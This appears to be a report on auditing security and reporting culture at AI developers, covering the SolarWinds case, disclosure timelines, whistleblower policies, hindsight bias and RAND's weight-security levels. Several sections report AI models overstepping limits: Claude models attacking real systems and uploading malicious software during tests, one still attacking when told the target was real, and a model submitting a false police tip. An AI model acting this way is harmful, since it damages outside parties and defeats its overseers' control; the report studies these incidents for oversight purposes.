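In an important part of the case, the SEC compared the "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website with what employees were writing to each other at the time. SolarWinds told customers in the statement that it gave staff only the access they needed, while internal presentations described access to critical systems as inappropriate. The statement also described strict password rules, yet one of the company's passwords was "solarwinds123."

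In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the SEC's claims about the company's disclosures after the attack and its theory that a law on accounting controls also covered cybersecurity. The judge also dismissed claims about blog posts and press releases, because the praise in them for the company's security was too vague to be false. But the judge allowed the fraud claims over the Security Statement to go ahead, because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement's descriptions of access and passwords were untrue.

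Those claims never reached trial because the SEC dropped the case on November 20, 2025, and gave up the right to bring it again. According to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the decision was "in the exercise of its discretion" and didn't necessarily reflect its view of any other case. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* says the SEC would have struggled at trial, because Brown hadn't drafted the statement and SolarWinds had published it for customers almost a year before the company had public investors who could have been misled.

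So no court ever decided whether the statement was false. The judge who ruled in 2024 was legally required to treat the SEC's allegations as true, and the withdrawal doesn't show that the statement was accurate. Most of the SEC's difficulties at trial would have concerned investors and intent. An auditor doesn't have to prove either, and only has to find out whether each claim was true on the day the company made it and, if it wasn't, who knew.

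Internal records can also exaggerate. A security team that wants a bigger budget has a reason to describe the company's defenses as terrible, so an alarming internal slide doesn't prove that a public claim is false. Suppose an AI developer says publicly that only staff who need a model's weights can reach them, but an internal presentation calls access "out of control." The auditor should get the list of accounts that could reach the weights that month, then ask the owners of 40 randomly chosen accounts why they needed access. If 15 of them can't give a reason, the public claim was false, whatever the presenter's motive.

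### Measuring how far and how fast

These cases suggest six indicators. The auditor needs the dates and names behind each one, because an average alone can be badly misleading.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share found internally | Incidents that the company's own staff or tools noticed first, divided by all known incidents | Uber learned of its 2016 breach from the hackers | Outsiders rarely notice an incident that doesn't affect them |
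| Time to detect | From the start of an incident to the first time someone notices it | The SingHealth hackers first got in during 2017, and staff noticed signs in June 2018 | It leaves out incidents that nobody has found |
| Time to escalate | From the first sign to the first person with authority to act | Four weeks at IHiS | A company may start the clock only when it opens a formal case |
| Time to disclose | From discovery to telling the people affected, the authorities and the public, each measured separately | A year at Uber | A company can put off "confirming" an incident |
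| Time to correct a false statement | From when someone at the company learns it is false to the public correction | More than three months for Microsoft's blog post, even counting only from when it told the review board | A company may deny that the statement was false |
| Treatment of people who raised concerns | Their later pay, promotions and departures, compared with those of similar colleagues | IHiS fired the employee who had disclosed a flaw to a competitor | There are few cases, and each has several possible explanations |

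A company's average time to detect incidents can rise because it has become better at finding them. Suppose a developer finds ten incidents, each after five days, then searches its old records and finds five more that are 200 days old. Its average jumps from 5 days to 70. The auditor should report incidents found by routine monitoring separately from those found by special searches, and should be wary of a company whose average is low because it has never searched its old records.

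### Anthropic's searches for incidents

Anthropic ran a search of this kind in 2026, checking about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its Claude models did during tests) for cases where a model had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. It found three incidents and disclosed them on July 30. But the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while collecting material to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9.

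Under the definitions above, Anthropic found the fourth incident internally and took about seven months to detect it. Calling the discovery internal is a little generous, because Anthropic might not have found the transcripts that month if it hadn't been preparing to show them to someone else. This is also an argument for outside access, which can lead a company to check its own records before anyone else reads them.

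Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. Even if the search could catch only 47 percent of such incidents, it would have a 5 percent chance of catching all four. All four also happened in tests that the same partner had built, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents. A company can test a search more thoroughly by adding several dozen varied, made-up incidents to the transcripts and counting how many it catches.

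### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. The police first learned of it when Anthropic told them on October 7.

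Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on several kinds of unintended behavior by Claude. Some cases involved the websites of federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

The disclosure is good evidence of candor. The tip was in a spam folder, so the police would probably never have learned where it came from, and Anthropic would have risked very little by saying nothing. By contrast, Uber executives paid to keep a breach secret when a regulator was already asking questions. Anthropic also published the report separately, instead of waiting for the next model release or one of the risk reports it issues every three to six months.

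Several things weaken this evidence. OpenAI had disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior by its models in September, so silence had become harder to defend. Anthropic was about six weeks from selling shares to the public, which gave it a legal reason to disclose problems before investors could complain that it hid them. Anthropic also chose the report's examples and judged their impact "minimal" itself. It left out the names of the organizations, partly because they had asked it to. That's reasonable, but it means outsiders can check very little beyond the Philadelphia case, which the police spoke about publicly. An auditor should ask for the full list of cases and pick some to examine.

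The delay, however, counts against Anthropic. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports the police's complaint that Anthropic didn't inform them for months. Anthropic took 81 days, which is poor for a company whose software had a complete record of what the model did. A spam filter, not Anthropic's monitoring, kept the tip from doing harm. Anthropic would have been just as late if the form had gone straight to a detective.

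However, the 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. If it noticed the tip on October 5, its detection was weak but its disclosure was prompt. If one of its searches had flagged the transcript in early September, its detection was better than it looks, but somebody then waited a month. Anthropic contacted the police two days before publishing its report, which could mean that it had only just found the tip, or that it waited until the report was ready to tell the people affected. An auditor can settle this with the date of the first alert and the messages that followed it.

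One slow case doesn't establish how quickly Anthropic usually detects such incidents. But this case and the January incident that Anthropic found in August suggest that in the first half of 2026 it depended heavily on searching old transcripts, which finds problems only after they happen. Monitoring that raised an alert when a model submitted a form to a real police force would have been much more useful.

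Anthropic's disclosure drew criticism from the police and prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Outsiders are entitled to react, but an auditor who marks a company down for each incident it discloses will end up favoring companies that disclose nothing. It is better to judge the disclosure separately from the incident. In this case, the disclosure reflects well on Anthropic even though the incident does not.

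### A breach that stayed inside OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions about the company's technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and had also told the board. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government.

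Bad news seems to have traveled well inside OpenAI in this case, but outsiders learned of it about 15 months later, from journalists. The executives' reasons for not disclosing it may have been sincere, and the law probably didn't require them to. But a company can't always tell quickly whether a hacker works for a government, and the FBI might have been able to help. An auditor would want to see what evidence the executives had when they decided.

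After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He has said that the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI denies this and says it fired him for leaking information. To choose between these accounts, an auditor would look at when managers first discussed firing him and how the company had treated other people who leaked something similar. The auditor would also look at what OpenAI did about the weaknesses the memo described.

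### Agreements that kept former employees quiet

Former employees are often the best source on how a company treats bad news, because the company no longer controls their promotions. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it. Vox reported that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, worth millions of dollars for some, and that the agreement barred signers from revealing that it existed.

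Sam Altman apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) links the dispute to the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, in which current and former employees of AI companies called for stronger protection for people who raise concerns.

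The terms could keep former employees quiet even if OpenAI never enforced them. An auditor who interviewed 20 former employees in 2023 and heard no complaints would have learned almost nothing, because those with complaints may have been unable to mention them. Before starting interviews, an auditor should ask for every version of the severance and confidentiality agreements the company has used, and get a written waiver that covers conversations with the audit team.

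Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. Meta has enforced one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, and an arbitrator's emergency ruling exposes her to a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The memoir is mostly about matters other than security, but the case may still discourage a Meta engineer from reporting a security weakness after leaving.

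### Whistleblower policies

The Future of Life Institute found that in mid-2025 OpenAI was the only major developer that had published its whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and xAI said they had policies that weren't public, according to their survey answers in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic has since published a policy that covers violations of its safety framework.

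For its 2026 index, the institute scored these policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. The table shows the five highest averages and some details behind them.

| Company | Average score | Full policy public? | Scored well on | Scored zero on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Yes | Letting investigators and anonymous reporters exchange messages | A separate channel for complaints about senior executives |
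| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | No | Protecting people who go to the media as a last resort | A reporting channel run by an outside firm |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Yes | Replying within seven days and reporting back within three months | Letting investigators and anonymous reporters exchange messages |
| Meta | 4.7 | No | Training staff to use the system | Stating that confidentiality agreements can't prevent safety reports |
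| xAI | 1.0 | No | Offering several ways to report | Protecting people who report violations of the safety framework |

The institute gave a zero wherever it had no information, so a zero may mean only that the company hasn't described a measure it has. For instance, California's SB 53 requires large developers to offer anonymous reporting, whether or not their published policies describe it. The scores also don't measure how the companies behave.

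All nine companies in the index scored zero on measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work, for example by tracking how long investigations take and how many whistleblowers suffer retaliation. They also scored zero on watching for retaliation for a year after an investigation ends. Neither would be difficult. Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen already publish annual statistics on whistleblower reports.

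*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* points out that employees usually try internal channels before they go to a regulator or a journalist. An auditor can therefore start with the log of internal reports. With the board's permission, the auditor can also submit a realistic test report, such as one about a shared administrator password, and record how long it takes to reach someone who could fix the problem. The person who runs the reporting system shouldn't know about the test in advance.

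The log should give the auditor a list of people to follow up, including those who have since left. The auditor can compare their careers with those of similar colleagues, as with people who delayed a launch, and should also check whether anyone fixed what they reported. A company might promote an employee who reported a weakness but leave the weakness in place. That would still discourage the next report, because few people will take a risk to report something they expect managers to ignore.

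The reason a company gives for a dismissal may also have nothing to do with the concern. In January 2026, OpenAI cited sexual discrimination when it fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. An auditor can't tell the real reason from the order of events, and one who treats every such case as retaliation will be wrong about some of them. The auditor should look for a complaint or poor review that predates the objection, and check how the company treated other employees accused of the same thing.

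## Testing whether the indicators mean anything

A reviewer who blames a breach on an earlier budget cut is inferring a cause from the order of events, as is an auditor who blames a dismissal on an earlier complaint. The reviewer also has the problem that almost every culture indicator auditors can borrow from post-incident reviews comes from a breached organization and was picked out by people who already knew about the breach.

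A skeptic could make a strong case for ignoring these indicators, based on three objections that are each partly right. Reviewers who know an incident occurred will find ignored warnings in any company's files. They seldom examine companies that avoided an incident, so they can't tell whether those companies also had old repair tickets and rejected budgets. And once companies learn what auditors look for, they will produce it. Equifax's chief executive made a milder version of this case when he objected that a breach doesn't prove carelessness.

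### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

In a 1975 experiment, reported in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003), students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating which outcome had happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

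Students who didn't know the result gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57 percent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with four outcomes each, and in all 24 comparisons people rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of about 11 percentage points. In a follow-up, students tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

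The students also rated how much each fact in the account had mattered, and these ratings are more worrying for post-incident reviews. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won gave it 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. A reviewer going through thousands of emails has to judge how much each one mattered in the same way.

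A security team might have 400 unfixed flaws, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker in this year, after fixing everything more dangerous. There is still a 33 percent chance that an attacker will use at least one of them. If one does, the reviewer will find a ticket for that flaw, perhaps with a comment urging someone to fix it soon. It will look like an ignored warning, though the other 399 tickets, which nobody will read, may have similar comments.

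Hindsight bias is well documented, though it doesn't appear every time. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which professional judges showed it in a criminal case. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failed ones. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, but their memories of what they had expected shifted toward what had happened. An auditor should therefore be careful when an engineer says after an incident that everyone saw it coming, and look for a message from before the incident in which someone predicted it.

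Outcome bias, a related problem, makes a decision seem worse after a bad result even when everyone agrees on the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, had 20 undergraduates rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case a physician chose a heart operation that killed 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although they knew the death rate both times. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.7 points higher after a success than after a failure. Of the eight students asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

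In another of their experiments, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. Participants knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the result. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found a larger effect. Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors graded the same diagnostic reasoning at 6.3 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.3 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or below meant insufficient performance.

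Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to hide it. So a breach is a good reason to examine the decision more closely. But once the auditor has documents showing what managers knew and considered, the breach shouldn't lower the managers' grade any further.

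The best reply to the skeptic is that some evidence, such as Equifax's 2015 audit, existed before anyone knew the outcome. Knowing about the breach may still affect how shocking the audit's backlog seems, so it makes sense to decide what counts as a large backlog before looking at any company's.

### Judging the record with the outcome hidden

Medicine has a practical remedy. *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery* (Bjellmo, Hjelle and colleagues, 2019) compared 19 Norwegian hospital births after which the baby died with 29 similar ones after which the baby survived. In all of them, the baby was positioned feet or bottom first. Four obstetricians reviewed the records, two of them without knowing which babies had died.

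All 48 births had followed the national guidelines of the time, so a compliance check would have found no difference between them. But the reviewers judged the care substandard in 7 of the 19 fatal cases and only 2 of the 29 others. The blinding was incomplete. One of the four reviewers knew the outcomes, wrote the summaries for the other three, and helped agree the final ratings, so knowledge of the outcomes may have influenced the result.

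An auditor could do this with security decisions:

1. Choose 15 postponed repairs that led to an incident or a near miss, and match each with two from the same period and a similar system that led to nothing.
2. Have someone outside the review team remove everything written after each decision, along with names and anything else that would identify a well-known incident.
3. Ask two reviewers to rate each decision separately, using only what remains, and save their ratings before anyone reveals the outcomes.

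If the reviewers criticize the harmless postponements as often as the harmful ones, the company may have poor habits and have been lucky, or the reviewers may be too strict. Either way, looking only at incidents would have been a poor way to identify careless decisions.

The same precaution applies to scoring an indicator. Emergency doctors use the HEART score, a checklist, to estimate the danger to patients with chest pain, and part of the score depends on how suspicious the patient's history sounds. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* warns that an assessor who knows that a patient later had serious heart trouble may rate the history as more suspicious, which makes the score look more predictive than it is. An indicator as vague as "poor risk management" has the same problem, which a specific one such as "no end date on the risk acceptance" avoids.

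Roese and Vohs (2012) suggest an easier remedy, which is to consider other causes that could have produced the same outcome. A reviewer could write a one-page account of how a careful company might have made the same decision, using only facts in the file. If the account is convincing, the decision is weak evidence about culture.

### The companies nobody investigated

Because reviewers study failures, it is hard to know how useful an indicator is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies suffer a breach in a given year, and that 90 percent of the breached companies and 70 percent of the others have large repair backlogs.

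| | Breached | Not breached | Share breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large backlog | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| No large backlog | 10 | 270 | 3.6% |
| All companies | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Learning that a company has a large backlog raises the odds of a breach only from 1:9 to 1:7, a factor of about 1.3, because most companies have one. Someone who studied only the breached companies would see a backlog at nine out of ten and could easily conclude that backlogs cause breaches.

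In this example, the absence of a backlog is more informative than its presence, because it cuts the odds of a breach to a third of what they were. A rarer indicator could be even more useful. If 30 percent of breached companies had switched off an important safeguard with no end date, and only 5 percent of the others had, finding this would multiply the odds by six and raise the chance of a breach from 10 to 40 percent. But a reviewer who saw only breached companies would probably call the backlog the more important problem, because it turned up three times as often.

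The Wall Street Journal's *Why Small Cybersecurity Decisions Can Expose Companies to Cyberattacks* (2022) describes an investigation of one breach that found at least 18 "semiconscious" decisions that had contributed to it or could have allowed others. That number is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a company that wasn't breached might have made 15 such decisions, or 40. The article also says that major attacks commonly involve directors who let managers take unlimited security risks in pursuit of growth, but many companies pursue growth, and most of them aren't reported to have had a major attack.

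Peer comparison, as in the review of Microsoft, partly fixes this by adding companies that weren't chosen for having failed. But a few peers can't show how common a lapse is. If an auditor checks three randomly chosen companies and none has the lapse, as many as 63 percent of all companies could plausibly still have it, because at that rate there would be a 5 percent chance that all three lacked it. The peers may also have had breaches they haven't noticed.

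Comparing an organization with its peers gives better evidence of what it could have done, and therefore of what it prioritized, because neither depends on how often a lapse leads to a breach.

### Studies that include companies without breaches

To find out which features of an organization go with fewer breaches, researchers have studied large samples that include organizations that had no breaches. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed roughly 4,000 to 5,900 American hospitals a year from 2005 to 2013 and matched them with 938 breaches. The study measured investment by counting the security technologies each hospital used, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. It had no figures on spending.

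The researchers expected hospitals with more of these security technologies to have fewer breaches, but each additional technology was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of a breach in 2005. Their explanation was that some hospitals adopt technology substantively, by building it into daily work, while others adopt it symbolically, to satisfy regulators and the public. The University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018) quotes one of the researchers, Emily Block, describing symbolic adopters as "the people who buy the alarm system for the sticker" and never turn it on.

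Among hospitals labeled symbolic, the odds of a breach associated with each additional technology rose by about 6 percent a year. In the substantive group, the risk leveled off after the first year. By 2013, the modeled chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher for symbolic hospitals.

This fits the idea that culture determines whether security tools work, but it is much weaker support than it seems:

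- The researchers never observed whether a hospital used its tools properly. A statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups by their breach histories, and the researchers then interpreted the groups as symbolic and substantive. It isn't surprising that groups formed from breach histories differ in breaches.
- Even in the substantive group, hospitals with more technologies didn't have fewer breaches. The researchers suggest that publicity about new tools may attract hackers. Hospitals with better tools may also notice more breaches.
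- When a hospital chain had a breach, the researchers counted every hospital in the chain. They found 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study that used the same databases but a narrower definition found 234.

An auditor can learn very little about how well an organization protects itself from a list of its security products. The researchers didn't expect this result, but it is probably the most useful one for an auditor.

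Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang (2013), in *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, studied executives from 2003 to 2008. They found fewer breaches at companies with an IT executive in the top management team. Companies also had fewer breaches when they paid IT executives higher salaries, and when IT executives' bonuses and shares differed more from those of other executives.

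*Essays on Information Risk Management in Electronic Markets* (Kwon, 2010) reports an earlier version of the analysis, covering 1,462 companies and 232 breaches. Companies with an IT executive among their highest-paid leaders had about 31 percent lower odds of a breach the next year. This result was statistically significant only by a lenient standard, with a plausible range from about 55 percent lower to 5 percent higher. The dissertation also linked turnover among IT executives to more breaches, but Kwon reported no significant link in a talk on the same research. An auditor shouldn't base a finding on a result that depends on the version of the analysis.

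Companies that promote IT executives may also differ from others in ways that the researchers couldn't measure. Breaches can also affect pay. *How repeat data breaches inform executive compensation* describes research at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, based on 1,484 examples, which found that executives other than the chief executive tend to get more incentive pay after repeated breaches. High pay for a security chief could therefore be a sign of earlier breaches. Kwon's use of pay from the year before each breach helps to rule this out, but not if the company had already been breached before then.

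*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* examined breaches from 2005 to 2017 and found fewer at companies whose chief executives had IT expertise. This finding is little use for comparing AI developers, because nearly all of them have technically knowledgeable leaders.

Auditors should treat studies by insurers and security vendors as coming from interested parties. Insurers have the advantage of holding records on customers who never made a claim, but they often rely on questionnaires that customers filled in to get coverage, and some also sell security advice. Vendors probably sell the products their findings support, such as tools for faster detection. Before using such a study, an auditor should check whether it includes companies without breaches, who measured the indicator, and whether the publisher also reported the products that made no difference.

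All these studies count publicly reported breaches, many of which involve lost laptops or stolen customer records. A frontier AI developer has to worry about an intelligence service copying a model's weights without leaving a trace. An indicator that predicts reported breaches well could still be bad at predicting that kind of theft.

### When companies manage to the indicators

An indicator is most informative before anyone has a reason to raise the score. Once a good score affects a contract or a bonus, people find ways to raise it that don't improve security (Goodhart's law). They don't have to be dishonest to do this, since a manager who is asked to reduce the number of overdue repairs will naturally start with the easiest ones.

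| Indicator | How a company can game it | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | Approve requests, then freeze the money later in the year | Compare approvals with invoices and wages paid |
| Security staffing | Hire people with security titles who have no power to change anything | Count the system changes that new staff made or blocked last quarter |
| Pay | Set a security target that nobody can miss | Apply the target to the year before it existed and see who would have failed |
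| Release delays | Plan an impossibly early launch, then call the inevitable delay a security decision | Check whether the product was otherwise ready on the original date |
| Known problems | Split easy findings into many small tickets | Count affected systems instead of tickets |
| Incident response | Fill the log with trivial incidents that staff close in minutes | Recalculate response times for serious incidents only |
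| Staff surveys | Hold the survey right after a campaign about speaking up | Repeat a few questions on a date that managers don't know |
| Peer comparison | Choose weak competitors as peers | Have the auditor choose, and include companies outside AI that face the same attackers |

A company can lower its share of overdue findings by splitting tickets, without fixing anything. If 30 of its 100 findings are overdue and it splits 40 of the others into five tickets each, it now has 260 findings, and the overdue share drops from 30 percent to 12 percent.

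Hiring is harder to judge because it costs money even when it achieves little. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) applies the distinction between symbolic and substantive adoption to the people companies hire after a breach. An auditor can do the same by asking what a new employee has stopped, changed or repaired.

When companies game an indicator, good results lose more of their value as evidence than bad ones. In the invented example above, a company without a large backlog had a third of the usual odds of a breach. Suppose that half of the companies with backlogs, breached or not, learn to hide them on paper. Now 55 percent of breached companies and 65 percent of the others appear to have no backlog, so appearing to have none lowers the odds of a breach by only about 15 percent. A visible backlog still raises the odds by a factor of 1.3, because we assumed that careless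 companies are no better at hiding backlogs than careful ones. If they were better at it, a visible backlog would also become weaker evidence of risk.

Auditors can slow the gaming of indicators by keeping some measures unannounced and changing them from one audit to the next. This makes years harder to compare, so it makes sense to keep a few fixed measures too and check them against the underlying records. It also helps to favor indicators that are hard to fake, such as a two-year history of engineers repairing old systems, over written policies, which a company can change in an afternoon.

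### Describing priorities and predicting breaches

Nobody is likely to prove soon that any of these indicators predicts the theft of an AI model, because there are too few developers and, as far as anyone knows, too few thefts. Suppose five careful developers each had a 5 percent chance of a serious theft per year, and five careless ones each had a 10 percent chance. Even after ten years of complete records, there would be a 22 percent chance that the careful group had suffered at least as many thefts as the careless group.

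Testing the indicators on something that happens often is more practical. Before a company's hired hackers begin their yearly tests, an auditor could rank 40 systems by their share of overdue findings. If the testers then got into 14 of the 20 worst systems and only 5 of the other 20, the indicator would be some evidence of how easy the systems are to attack. It might still fail to predict what a foreign intelligence service could do, and it wouldn't show whether culture or old equipment was to blame.

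An indicator can accurately describe a company's priorities without predicting breaches. If managers refused security requests far more often than product requests of similar cost and quality, and wrote that they did so to meet a launch date, then they put the launch first. That is true even if no one ever attacks the company, or if the rejected projects would have been useless.

An auditor with good records can say that a company repeatedly put its schedule ahead of known security repairs, and can identify the decisions where this happened. The auditor can also say that particular weaknesses would make an attack easier, if testers have shown this. But the available research doesn't support a statement such as "this culture makes a breach twice as likely," and an auditor who makes one should have to show where the number came from.

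## Reaching a judgment about an AI developer

Most of the indicators come from hospitals, banks and government agencies, so before drawing any conclusion, the auditor has to decide which of them mean the same thing at an AI developer.

| Indicator | Use at an AI developer | Evidence needed | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security requests refused, compared with product requests | Directly usable | Every request and reply, including early drafts | The security proposals were weaker or duplicated existing tools |
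| Security spending compared with exposure | Usable if exposure means the accounts, held by people or AI agents, that can reach model weights | Spending records and access lists for at least two years | Much of the cost is fixed |
| Security spending as a share of revenue | Unsuitable, because revenue can double while the systems at risk stay the same | Use spending compared with exposure instead | Revenue grew faster than the need for protection |
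| Pay for security results | Usable if it covers shares as well as bonuses, for everyone who can approve a training run | Pay plans and actual payments | Nobody lost pay because nothing went wrong that year |
| Careers of people who delayed a launch | Usable as individual cases, since there are too few for statistics | Performance reviews from before and after the delay | The person was already doing badly |
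| Overdue findings | Usable if the company also sets deadlines for weaknesses with no official severity score, such as an AI agent getting around its limits | The full database, with some repairs retested | The repair depends on a supplier |
| Risk acceptances renewed after the facts changed | Directly usable | Every version of the form and the current access list | Someone reviewed the risk but didn't update the form |
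| Overridden security objections | Usable if it includes decisions to start training or to use a model internally, because a thief can steal weights before release | Decision records and messages from the time | Another safeguard had already dealt with the problem |
| Time to escalate an incident | Usable if it includes incidents that the company's own models cause | Logs showing the first sign and the first person with authority to act | The first sign looked like hundreds of false alarms |
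| Gap between staff and managers on speaking up | Usable if the auditor separates security staff and recent hires from everyone else | Raw survey answers and private interviews | A dispute about something else, such as pay, lowered the staff's answers |
| Public claims that internal records contradict | Directly usable | Records from the day of the claim | The internal author exaggerated to win a bigger budget |
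| Number of known breaches | Unsuitable, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place | Use near misses and test results instead | A low number may reflect luck or poor detection |

### What differs from ordinary cybersecurity

Besides defending the company against people, as most security teams do, an AI developer's security team has to contain the company's own products. In incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models attacked real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. One model uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's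 *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

The bad connection doesn't fully explain this, because Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. An auditor therefore has to ask both a security question, who checked the network, and a safety question, why the model was willing to attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a tool the company built afterward that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person. The company also found configuration errors that its models had used without compromising any outside system. Near misses like these are useful in an audit because the auditor can ask how long each error had been there and whether anyone had noticed it.

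Peer comparison is harder too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only 12 companies with published policies, and some of them don't build the most capable models. The leading developers also hire from one another, so they may overlook the same weaknesses. An auditor can still compare individual controls with those at cloud providers and chip designers.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI risk management standards predate today's general-purpose models, and that there is little stable scientific consensus on which to base new ones. Brundage and colleagues likewise found no generally accepted audit criteria detailed enough for frontier AI. The auditor therefore has to write some of the criteria and should publish them, because otherwise readers can't tell a strict audit from an easy one.

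AI developers also change unusually quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that training compute grows four to five times a year and that major releases come about every 110 days. Compute growing that fast at least doubles in six months, so records from six months earlier may describe a much smaller operation. Rapid hiring also makes interviews less informative. If a company's headcount doubles in a year and nobody leaves, half of its staff weren't there for any problem more than a year old. New employees may say they feel free to raise concerns only because they haven't tried it yet.

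Finally, a developer may get no warning before a serious theft. A bank usually suffers many small frauds before a large one and can learn about its weaknesses from each, but the first theft of a model's weights could do serious harm. Staged thefts, in which hired testers try to get a dummy file out of the network, can partly substitute for those smaller incidents.

### RAND's security levels

Auditors at least have a benchmark for protecting model weights. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop. The right-hand column shows only the requirements closest to culture, taken from much longer lists.

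| Level | Attackers it should stop | Requirements closest to culture |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | New employees get basic security training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Managers promote a security mindset |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | The company keeps a risk register and has a program against insider threats |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, in most of their standard operations | The security team can refuse to compromise, and preventing leaks comes before other goals |
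| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | Security comes well ahead of keeping systems available |

The top two levels include requirements for the company's priorities. A company that prioritized keeping its service running over replacing its keys, as Microsoft did, would fall short of SL5 however good its equipment.

The levels let an auditor turn a vague claim into a checklist. If a developer says its weights are safe from criminals and insiders, it is claiming roughly SL3, and the auditor can ask what it does in place of each SL3 measure it lacks. RAND didn't intend the lists as a complete standard, so a missing measure doesn't prove a failure. Its experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.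 They also disagreed about whether the number of people with access to the weights had to be cut to the low tens.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier developers at roughly SL3, though this is an outsider's estimate. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard that aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

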